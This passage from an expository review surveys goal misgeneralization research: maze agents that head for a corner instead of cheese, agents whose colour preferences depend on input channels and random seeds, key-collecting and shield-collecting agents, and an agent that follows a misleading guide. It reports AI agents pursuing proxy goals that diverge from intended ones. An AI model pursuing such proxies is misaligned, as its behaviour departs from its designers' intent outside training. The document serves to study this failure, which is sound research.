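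These interventions are stronger evidence than detecting the cheese in a network's internal values. In a different network for the same game, *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell from a layer's output whether there was cheese at one particular position. The classifiers were about 99% accurate at many layers, which shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. The edits by Mini and colleagues show that their network does use it to choose where to go.

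### Where the corner takes over

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up on the size-5 network, looked for where in the network the corner replaces the cheese as the agent's goal. Several channels in the last convolutional layer seemed to represent directions. For example, high values in channel 121 made the agent go up.

The follow-up tested the agent in 1,000 training-type mazes where this channel was highly active at the decision square. Up led to the cheese in 99.5% of them, and the agent almost always went up. In 1,000 mazes with cheese outside the training region, again with high activity in the channel, the agent still went up 95% of the time, but up led to the cheese in only 39%. In the rest, it led to the corner. A channel for "right" behaved in nearly the same way. In training, high activity in either channel had reliably indicated the direction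 of the cheese, and the later layers continued to act on it when it no longer did.

Setting channel 121 to zero raised the agent's success from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner. This confirms that the channel causes upward moves. It is weaker evidence that the channel encodes the wrong goal, because the agent rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so weakening any tendency to go up would probably have helped.

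The follow-up suggests that the agent may have first learned to go to the corner and then gradually learned to go to the cheese. Some of the earlier goal would then have survived because training had little left to correct once the agent reached the cheese in every training maze. Nobody has tested this on the original network. One could test it by saving copies of a network during training and running each on mazes with cheese far from the corner. If the guess is right, early copies should go to the corner much more consistently than later ones.

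### Goals that depend on the situation

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that features of the maze affect which one it pursues. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful of the three predictors. This is evidence against a simpler account, in which the network has one fixed preference and cheese and corner each have a set value that shrinks with the number of steps needed to reach them. On that account, the straight-line distance should have no influence of its own. A more complicated single preference might still fit, for instance one that gives cheese a higher value near the corner, but it would predict the same choices as two goals whose strength depends on the situation.

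Either way, whether this agent adopted the intended goal or the proxy is a matter of degree, and the result depends on the test mazes. The network reached the cheese in 71% of the random mazes with a decision square, but in only 40% of the 15-by-15 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports an extremely low success rate in 25-by-25 mazes of that kind. A single percentage therefore describes the agent's behavior only in a particular set of mazes. The regression is more informative because it predicts how the agent's choice will change when the cheese moves.

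## A yellow line: colour, shape or the random seed

In CoinRun and the corner maze, an agent could earn its reward by learning to reach either an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues ran another maze experiment in which learning a place didn't help, because the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a new random spot each time. They then tested the agent in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem instead. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

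This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and a success if they wanted it to seek yellow things. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as generalizing by colour rather than shape. It may prefer colour because each pixel reaches the network as red, green and blue values, whereas the network has to work out shape from several pixels together. In image classification, *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* estimated that a network needs about 1,200 parameters to represent colour and 17,600 to represent shape, and found that networks tended to prefer cues that needed fewer parameters.

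Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated whether this had happened. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

### Lines that vanished

They first found flaws in the original test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the picture for the network, which can make a thin line disappear in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in about 20%. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

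For a rough estimate of how much the vanishing lines could matter, suppose the objects vanish independently at the rates above. An agent with no preference, which goes to whichever object it can see and picks at random if it can see both or neither, would take the gem 65% of the time. Even an agent that always chose a visible line over a gem would take the gem 45% of the time. Vanishing lines therefore can't explain the whole 89%, but in about half the tests the agent probably had no visible line to choose.

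The line also vanished during training, so the agent may have learned a way of searching for a goal it couldn't see, such as "follow the left wall", which Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest. Some of their own agents seemed to search systematically. In mazes where both objects were invisible, these agents took 38 steps on average to reach one, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

To remove these flaws, they redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours, with the red, green and blue values each fully on or fully off. They used only mazes of 5 by 5 squares, where both shapes stayed visible after shrinking. They also removed dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and ended the test episode when the agent reached either object. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained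 still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

### One hundred agents that differ only in their seed

They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Choosing an object in 50% of episodes counts as no preference, and 80% counts as a full preference because agents sometimes step on the other object by accident. The original 89% isn't comparable with these percentages because Langosco and colleagues left out the mazes where the agent had to cross the line.

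Most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several others were just as competent but had no preference. So far, these results agree with the report by Langosco and colleagues that the behaviour was consistent across seeds.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents now went to the line instead of the gem, while others still went to the gem. When the line was blue, some agents became less competent. If the agents had simply preferred colour to shape, a green line should have attracted them no more than a red one, since neither is yellow.

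### How a colour channel can look like a preference for shape

The proposed explanation starts from how the network receives colour. The image consists of three separate grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so a yellow object appears in two of the grids. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
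|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

During training, the yellow line looks the same in the red and green channels, so a network can find it through either one and earn the same reward.

Suppose one agent happens to learn to look for a bright diagonal line in the green channel and ignore the red channel. In a maze with a green line and a yellow gem, both objects are equally bright in the green channel. Only the line has the right shape, so the agent goes to it. To an observer, the agent seems to prefer shape to colour.

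The same agent then enters a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. The red line does not appear in the green channel, so the agent can detect only the gem and goes to it, even though it has the wrong shape. The agent now seems to prefer colour to shape, although it has not changed. An agent that used only the red channel would instead choose the red line over the gem, and the gem over the green line.

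The agents that clearly preferred the green line to the yellow gem must have learned something about the line's shape as well as its colour channel. An agent that looked for any bright patch in the green channel would choose the line only about 50% of the time.

The explanation also has to account for the difference between the red and green tests. If some agents used the red channel and others the green, roughly equal numbers should have preferred the red line and the green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures caused the difference, because the textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue and so could make the line easier to see in one channel than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more similar. This supports their suspicion, and means that the first agents' apparent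 preference for colour depended partly on the background textures.

### What the channels do not explain

To test the explanation further, they gave the agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. The agents that preferred the red line had lost some competence, while those that preferred the green line had not. The colours of the walls or the mouse may be responsible.

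If the channel explanation is right, agents that choose the green line over the red line should also choose the yellow gem over the red line, because both choices come from ignoring red. A linear regression across the 100 agents confirmed this pattern. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the gem over the red line (R² = 0.56).

The remaining 44% is too large to be measurement error. With 1,000 episodes per agent, chance should shift each score by only about 1.6 percentage points, and the agents' scores differed by far more. Some of the remainder could come from fitting a straight line to scores that level off near 20% and 80%. But at least one agent's preferences contradict the explanation. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest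 that it had learned both shape and colour, and that shape mattered more to it.

The regression is also a fairly indirect test, since the red line appears in both choices. Anything that made an agent avoid red lines would produce the same correlation. A more direct test would put a red line alone in a black maze. An agent that uses only the green channel should do no better there than in an empty maze.

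A further experiment also conflicted with the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line appeared in only one colour channel. They expected no goal misgeneralization, because the agents had no choice of channel to make. In a test with a yellow line and a red gem, both objects appear in the red channel but only the line has the right shape, so the agents should have gone to the line. Instead, they split roughly evenly between the two, and the paper does not explain why.

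Some agents may have avoided the yellow line because of the green in it. This fits other tests of the same agents, in which some picked a red line over a blue or green one more than 80% of the time. An agent that merely ignored the other object should pick the red line less often than that. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents avoided the blue and green lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls. If so, a network can learn that one colour signals "the goal" and that another signals "not the goal", even when no such object appeared in training.

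### Colour as a property of the input

"Agents prefer colour" is a misleading description of what the agents in these experiments learned. A person sees yellow as a single colour, equally different from red and green, but the network receives no such category. An agent that relies on the green channel cannot distinguish a green line from a yellow one, or detect a red line on a black background. The labels "colour" and "shape" left out the feature that best predicted many of the agents' choices.

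Salience therefore depends on both the world and how the designers encode it. Both the flaws and the findings in the maze concern what Hermann and colleagues call availability. Shrinking the image made gems easier to detect than lines, and the background textures probably made one channel more useful than another. A different encoding could also have changed the result. If the designers had described each pixel by its hue, saturation and brightness, pure red, green and yellow would all have had full brightness. An agent could then have found the training line by brightness alone, and the colour of the test line would not have mattered.

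The distinctions an agent has already learned also matter. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, trained agents to walk up to the object that a word named in a simulated 3D room. Some words were ambiguous. For example, an agent might learn "dax" only from black pencils, then have to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork when asked for a dax. Agents that had learned eight colour words and no shape words chose by colour. So did agents that had learned eight words of each kind, which the researchers suggest may be because colour is directly available in the pixels. But agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape, so suitable training could reverse the preference for colour. Brown and Young likewise found that shape tended to outweigh colour in a different maze.

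To predict how an agent will generalize, a designer therefore needs to know the encoding, the backgrounds and the training tasks. But agents that share all three can still end up with opposite preferences, as in the green-line test.

### Rare agents among 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, to see how unusual an agent could become through its random seed alone. White appears in all three colour channels, so there were more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results for outliers.

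Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Under the channel explanation, this agent may have relied on the blue channel, where the yellow line does not appear. If so, it is surprising that only one agent did this. Most of the others may have combined several channels.

Two agents did not prefer the white line from training over a yellow one, as if they ignored blue. Agent-2875 was strongly attracted to purple lines, and did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Agent-9510 lost much of its competence when the maze contained two white lines, even though it had learned to seek white lines. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and stayed highly competent in every test.

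Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimate that about 1 in 500 agents is such an outlier. The estimate is loose, because one case among 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also looked for oddities after seeing the data, across many measures, and with enough measures some agent will look unusual on one of them. They dismissed Agent-6406 for this reason. It seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its scores were so close to 50% that the cycle was almost certainly a statistical accident. Agent-439's preference is strong and was measured over 1,000 episodes, so it is hard to attribute to luck in the test levels.

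Small sets of runs would usually miss such agents, and a single run cannot show whether its behaviour is typical. If one run in 500 produces a particular behaviour, an experiment with ten seeds has a 2% chance of including it, and one with 100 seeds has an 18% chance. Finding at least one case with 95% probability takes about 1,500 runs.

### Seeds in other networks

An earlier experiment found that seeds also affected preferences in image classifiers. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 copies of one classifier on photographs, changing only the seed. They measured how often each network matched a new object with one of the same shape rather than one of the same colour. On 50 sets of images, the networks chose the same shape 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points between networks. The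 networks were almost equally accurate as classifiers, and accuracy did not predict how much they favoured shape.

The standard deviation of 4.9 points is only two or three of the 50 image sets, though the researchers call this variation large. The choice of test images made a bigger difference, as the average rose to 96% on a second collection with plain white backgrounds. The seed changed how strongly these classifiers favoured shape, whereas in the maze it could reverse an agent's choice. Hill and colleagues attribute the classifiers' general preference for shape to their training photographs, which had many more categories based on shape than on colour.

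Reinforcement learning agents trained with different random seeds can behave differently even in their training environment. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. Standard methods earned high returns, but the resulting policies often behaved very differently from one another. In a running task, one agent began with a small hop, another walked first, and a third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

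They propose making an agent act more randomly wherever its estimates of future return are unreliable. Their proof covers agents that choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the estimated return of an action and α, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. If α is at least 1/κ times the largest disagreement between two runs' estimates, for a constant κ, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the runs' policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most 2κ. Another run's estimates aren't available within a single run, so the method uses the disagreement between two critics trained side by side. In the experiments, it cut the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100 with little loss of return when well tuned.

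This would not necessarily make agents adopt the same goal, because Hussing and colleagues measure divergence only in states that the trained policies visit. One agent might find a yellow line through the red channel and another through the green channel. If they took identical steps in every training maze, they would count as perfectly consistent, but they could still go to different objects in the test. Agents could also be consistent because they all pursue the same proxy.

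Work on language models shows a similar gap between scores and behaviour. *DAGent* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research tasks, repeated its reinforcement learning with three seeds. Standard deviations were below 1.6 percentage points on all three benchmarks, and the better of its two training methods stayed ahead with every seed. The seed could change less than in the maze, because it affected only the order of the training data and the starting values of a small set of added weights. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured what it calls behavioural dependence, with three seeds for each of two reward functions. Under the reward for accuracy, the measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so its sign depended on the seed. The spread between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards.

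## Keys, shields and guides: proxies that help reach the goal

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the proxy merely coincided with the reward. Other proxies help the agent reach the goal. An agent that has to unlock chests must first collect keys, so pursuing keys is part of doing the task well. The failure appears only when the agent keeps collecting keys it no longer needs.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues built a game around this idea, which Barnett had proposed in 2019. They adapted Heist, another Procgen game, into a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward.

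Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although at least half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

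A small example shows how little this preference costs in training. Suppose a training level has 3 keys and 6 chests, a test level has 6 keys and 3 chests, and each trip from one object to the next takes 10 steps. If a chest is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.999, as in these experiments, the returns are:

| Policy | Training level | Test level |
|---|---|---|
| Take each key straight to a chest | 2.883 | 2.883 |
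| Collect every key, then open chests | 2.854 | 2.769 |

In training, collecting every key first lowers the return by about 1%, because the agent opens the same three chests slightly later. The reduction is even smaller if the agent opens chests it passes on the way to the next key, and with so many chests it will pass some.

The agent also never encounters a useless key in training. Each opened chest uses up one key, so the closed chests in this level always outnumber the keys left in the maze and the inventory. The rule "another key is worth another chest" is therefore correct in every training state and fails only when keys outnumber chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used a grid-world version of the game to examine how many levels with more keys than chests it takes to prevent the failure.

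Langosco and colleagues report that the agent's reward was much lower in the test than in training. The detour alone would not explain a large drop, since in the example it reduces the return by only 4% if the agent opens all the chests afterwards. Unless the test levels offered less reward, the agent must often have left chests unopened, because it ran out of time or because it was trying to reach the keys in the inventory display.

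### Shields after the monsters have gone

Langosco and colleagues used one ratio of keys to chests in training and another in the test. Shah and colleagues varied the training conditions in a similar game, the monster gridworld. The agent sees the whole 14-by-14 grid, which starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple. If a monster catches it, it loses 1 point, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it cannot outrun them for long. In one example episode, an agent without a shield lost 4 points in three turns.

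The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone. The agent can carry ten shields, twice as many as it needs for five monsters.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, using ten seeds for each length and at least 3 billion steps per run. They discarded the best and worst seed for each length and tested the other eight agents on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

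Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but trained agents often destroy them all after that. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents, and both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random after the monsters were gone.

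The agent trained for 3 billion steps, or 120 million episodes of 25 steps, so a shortage of training does not explain the failure. However, the short episodes gave it little time without monsters. If it destroyed the last monster on step 22, it had three steps left, which is rarely enough to reach more than one apple, so preferring a shield at that point would lose it very little reward. In a 200-step episode, the same preference could make it miss apples for well over 100 steps.

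### Following a guide who is wrong

Researchers designed both of these games to produce goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also found it in an agent that a team at DeepMind had trained for another purpose. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes this agent, which was meant to learn a route by watching someone else. In its 3D world, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in a cyclic order that changes with each episode. It always earns 1 point for the first sphere. After that, it earns 1 point for each sphere in the correct order and loses 1 point for each wrong one. The reverse of the correct order also counts as correct.

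The agent is not told the order, and with five spheres, a random order is right only 1 time in 12. Under these rules, an agent that keeps moving between spheres at random loses about 0.2 points per visit in the long run. Agents trained alone learned to avoid the spheres and scored 0.

The team therefore added an expert bot, which visits the spheres in the correct order but sometimes disappears. The agent's reward depends only on its own visits, not on following the bot, but its network is also trained to predict the bot's position relative to the agent. After training, the agent copied the bot closely and continued along the same route after it disappeared. In 1,000 trials, the bot demonstrated one of the two correct directions, and the agent took that direction in every cycle it completed correctly.

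Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They tested the agent with 100 random seeds in worlds with five spheres. It followed the anti-expert and got a clearly negative return, far worse than the 0 or 1 that an agent usually scores by doing nothing or moving at random. A perfect follower would earn 1 point for the first sphere and lose 1 for each later one, for a total of −8 after ten spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues also show an episode in which the agent keeps to a wrong route after the guide has left.

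The agent's observations included the rewards it had received, so it had the information it needed to stop following. But training was over, so the rewards no longer changed the network's weights. They could affect the agent's behaviour only as an input, like the position of a sphere, and only if the network had learned how to respond to them.

Training gave the agent little chance to learn the right response. Bhoopchand and colleagues note that it had met only near-perfect experts. When it lost a point in training, it had probably made a mistake, such as entering the wrong sphere, and it usually did best to go back to following the expert. A negative reward may even have made the agent follow more closely. The researchers suggest training with a variety of guides, including unreliable ones and ones with different goals, so that the agent learns when to stop copying.

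### A curriculum that kept the agent dependent

The way the team adjusted the difficulty of training may also have mattered. They measured how much the agent benefited from the expert with the formula

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present for the whole episode, for the first half, and not at all. An agent that scores as well alone as with the expert gets a CT near 0. One that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing gets about 0.75, and one that also remembers the route gets about 1.

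*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work, describes an agent trained in a small, fixed world with four spheres. The agent first learned to follow, then to remember the route. Finally, it learned to find the order by trying out spheres and no longer needed the proxy, so CT fell back towards 0 while its score continued to rise.

The agent that Shah and colleagues tested was trained differently, with an automatic curriculum that made the worlds harder when CT was high and easier when it was low. This kept CT between about 0.75 and 0.85, so the agent never became independent of the expert. In a simpler experiment, where the curriculum controlled only the size of the world, the agent also never reached the last stage. An agent from the fixed world would therefore be useful to pair with an anti-expert, because it has already learned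 to respond to lost points by trying another order.

### The density explanation

Langosco and colleagues suggest that reward density is one reason their agent learned to collect keys. An agent might learn the denser proxy first and then have little reason to replace it. But keys and shields earned no reward in these games, so density could matter only through the agent's own predictions of reward.

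*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes how, once an agent has learned to predict reward, its predictions can act as a secondary reward. Suppose an untrained agent wanders into a key and later into a chest. The critic starts to associate holding a key with a higher return. The next time the agent picks up a key, the predicted return rises immediately, and PPO makes the preceding actions more probable even if the agent never finds a chest.

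Each chest requires a key, so an agent always picks up a key before it opens a chest, and it picks up at least as many keys as it opens chests. The difference is largest while the agent is unskilled and often fails to find a chest. Once it plays well, it picks up three keys and opens three chests in the example above, so the proxy is no longer denser than the goal. Density could therefore explain why an agent first learns to pursue keys, but not why it continues to do so. That depends on how little pursuing keys reduces its reward in training.

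The coloured spheres best support the claim about the order of learning. Agents earned frequent reward by following the expert, whereas experimenting would have lost them points. They learned to follow long before they learned to find the correct order of the spheres themselves. But the agent in the fixed world shows that an agent can learn a proxy first and later drop it.

Shah and colleagues saw a similar sequence in another game, the tree gridworld, where the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops and the world never resets. The grid holds at most ten trees, and they grow back faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent first learned to chop quickly and indiscriminately. This raised its reward immediately, but it wiped out the trees in most copies of the world and left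 the agent with almost no reward for a long time. Eventually the agent learned to leave trees standing when there were few, which increased its reward only later, and it usually kept between six and nine.

The monster gridworld is weaker evidence for the density explanation. It starts with as many apples as shields, and apples earn points directly, so shields have no obvious advantage in frequency. Lengthening episodes from 25 to 100 steps removed the failure without changing the rules for apples or shields. The agent's experience of a world without monsters better explains that result.

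### Why a limited agent might benefit from a proxy

Langosco and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues for a further argument, which is that a limited agent can earn more of the true reward if it trains on a different one. In one experiment, an agent looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and the agent cannot see it from anywhere else. When the agent eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent plans its moves with a learned model, which wrongly assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant. Singh and colleagues compared three versions over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, averaging over 200 sampled environments:

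| What the agent was rewarded for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating worms | 1.1 |
| Eating worms and taking actions it had not tried recently | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck because its model predicted food where it had found food before. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and taking an action the agent had not recently taken in the same situation at 0.989. This made the agent search the corridors systematically.

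The benefit of a modified reward depends on the agent's limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the agent see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. The modified reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference at depth 0, where the agent moved at random, or at depth 8 and above, where it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere.

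In these experiments, Singh, Sorg and their colleagues searched for the best reward to train an agent on, whereas Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent only for opening chests. The argument applies to the second agent only if training can favour an internal preference for keys because that preference helps a limited network earn more reward. This is plausible, since the agent's network had no memory and "go to the nearest key" is easier to compute than a route that matches keys with chests. If it is right, an agent whose network has more memory or capacity should collect fewer needless keys. But that agent would still not have encountered surplus keys in training, so removing the network's limits might not be enough to stop it collecting them.

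### Means, ends and simple rules

The agent may have pursued keys only to open chests, while acting as if chests were still plentiful. In that case, it would have had the intended goal but misjudged how scarce keys were.

Experimenters could test the two accounts by gradually removing chests while keeping the number of keys fixed. An agent that valued keys only for opening chests should then collect fewer keys, provided its estimate responded to the chests it could see. An agent that valued keys for themselves should still collect them all.

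The agent's pursuit of keys in its inventory seems to favour the second account, since collecting them again could not open another chest. But in the test, the network may have failed to distinguish the keys in a full inventory from keys the agent had yet to collect. Keys were scarce in training and the agent could soon use them, so it probably seldom saw many in the inventory display.

The monster gridworld is also inconclusive. Shah and colleagues place the goal of the 25-step agents between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. An agent could behave this way because it valued shields as protection but underestimated how safe it was without monsters, or because it had a fixed preference for both shields and apples.

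*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post discussing these examples, proposes simplicity as the explanation instead. "Collect shields and apples" works in short episodes and is simpler than "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples". The post suggests that a simpler goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it and training is more likely to find one. The post has no experiments to test this conjecture, and a commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. The tree gridworld cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because indiscriminate chopping is simpler than restraint and also brings reward sooner.

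One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows that a similar failure can occur without reinforcement learning, so density of reward cannot explain it. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as *j + o − 6*. Every example had two unknown variables, and the computer in the dialogue asked for their values before answering. When the expression had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, the model still asked a question such as "What's 6?", even though the prompt stated that the computer gives the answer when it knows all the values. Asking a question had been a necessary step in every example, much as collecting a key was in every training maze.

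An experiment with keys and chests could test the effect of density more directly. Some agents would train in mazes where every key is next to a chest, and others in mazes where the chests are far from the keys. Both kinds of maze would have twice as many chests as keys. In the first group, reward would follow almost immediately after an agent picks up a key, so the proxy would have little advantage in density. If density matters, these agents should collect fewer unneeded keys than the second group when both are given the same test. If the cause is only that keys were never useless in training, the two groups should behave alike.

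## How rare distinguishing levels can be before the proxy wins

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how small the share of distinguishing levels can be before agents go back to the proxy, which the CoinRun and corner maze experiments did not. They used three grid worlds, with shares (α) from 0.00001 to 0.1. They were mainly testing a method that picks training levels by regret, and trained other agents on randomly drawn levels for comparison. For the comparison agents, they also varied the length of training, how strongly the input marked the proxy, and how far from the corner the cheese could be placed.

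### Which levels count as distinguishing

Let R be the intended reward, R̃ the proxy reward, and V^R(π; θ) the expected return that policy π earns under R in level θ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define two kinds of level:

- θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal under R̃ is also optimal under R.
- θ is C-distinguishing if at least one policy π that is optimal under R̃ has V^R(π; θ) < max V^R(π′; θ) − C, where the maximum is over all policies π′.

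In the corridor from the introduction, suppose the proxy reward is for entering cell 10. With the coin in cell 2, walking right has a regret of 0.970, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.970.

The words "at least one" make the second definition quite weak. If the coin is in cell 8, the episode ends there, so no policy can enter cell 10. Every policy then earns a proxy return of zero, so every policy is optimal under the proxy, including one that stands still. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though an agent that walks right collects the coin and loses nothing. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing. This means the share α can overstate how often training penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy.

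### When a proxy is good enough for training

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Let ε be the slack, meaning how far a policy's expected return can fall below the best and still be acceptable. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of training levels is C-distinguishing, and that the rest are non-distinguishing. In the new setting, the C-distinguishing share is β, which is larger than α. Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy with all of these properties:

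- its expected return in training is within ε of the best;
- it is optimal for the proxy in the new setting;
- its return under the intended goal in the new setting is more than βC below the best.

The proof builds this policy level by level, which is possible because the agent can see which level it is in. In each non-distinguishing level, the policy follows any strategy that is optimal for the proxy. By definition this is also optimal for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. In each C-distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal strategy that loses more than C, and the definition guarantees that there is one. No level can cost it more than 1, so if π* is optimal in every level,

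V^R(π; training) ≥ V^R(π*; training) − α ≥ V^R(π*; training) − ε

In the new setting, the policy loses more than C on a fraction β of levels. If α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, its return would be within 0.01 of the best possible in training and more than 0.9 below the best possible in the new setting.

Such a loss is small in the grid worlds. The discount factor is 0.999, so cheese 20 steps away is worth about 0.98. An agent that misses the cheese in 0.1% of levels loses about 0.001 on average, the same as if it wasted one step in every level. Missing the cheese in 1% of levels loses as much as wasting ten steps in every level, and missing it in 10% loses as much as wasting 105.

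The theorem shows only that a proxy-pursuing policy is acceptable. Policies that seek the cheese are acceptable too, and the theorem does not account for the inductive bias that would favour one over another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar result for training that is fully ambiguous between two goals, which corresponds to α = 0. The paper applies this result to a model trained on labels that are always correct. The model may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human would give, which differ only on examples that would fool the human.

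One also can't use the theorem to predict a threshold without knowing ε. An agent that pursues the proxy falls short of the best return by at least the reward it gives up in distinguishing levels, so one can always choose an ε that fits the outcome. A prediction would need a separate estimate of ε, for example from how many steps trained agents waste in non-distinguishing levels.

### Three grid worlds

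All three worlds are 13-by-13 mazes in which a mouse moves one square at a time. Each square has a 25% chance of being a wall.

| World | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed independently | Reach the dish |
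| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests |

The first and third are versions of games by Langosco and colleagues. The second adapts their maze with the yellow line, but gives the mouse a dish to pursue instead of a colour. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish, so it earns nothing if it goes to a dish that is separate from the cheese.

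The agent's input is a stack of 15-by-15 grids, or channels, rather than a picture of the maze, so objects don't vanish as they did in the yellow-line maze. Each square in a channel is 0 or 1. One channel marks the walls, one marks the mouse, and others mark the objects. In the dish world, six identical channels mark the dish and only one marks the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the extra dish channels to encourage agents to learn the proxy.

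The labels in the table are approximate. About 7% of levels with randomly placed cheese are unsolvable because walls cut off the cheese, and these provide no evidence for either goal. With keys and chests, the best order to collect things depends on the layout, and sometimes all the keys lie along the best route anyway.

The agents used nearly the same network design as in the CoinRun experiments and trained with PPO. In each round of training, the program drew 256 new levels, ran the agent for 128 steps in each, and updated the network on the results. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese worlds and 400 million in the keys-and-chests world.

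### Where the proxy took over

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. In the corner world and the keys-and-chests world, agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

Dividing 200 million training steps by 128 gives about 1.56 million level draws, and multiplying that by α gives the number of distinguishing levels an agent meets. The table shows this number and the goal that agents mostly pursued in the two cheese worlds.

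| α | Distinguishing levels in training | Average per batch of 256 | Corner world | Dish world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16 | 0.003 | corner | dish |
| 0.0001 | 156 | 0.03 | corner | dish |
| 0.001 | 1,560 | 0.26 | corner | dish |
| 0.01 | 15,600 | 2.6 | corner | cheese |
| 0.1 | 156,000 | 26 | cheese | cheese |

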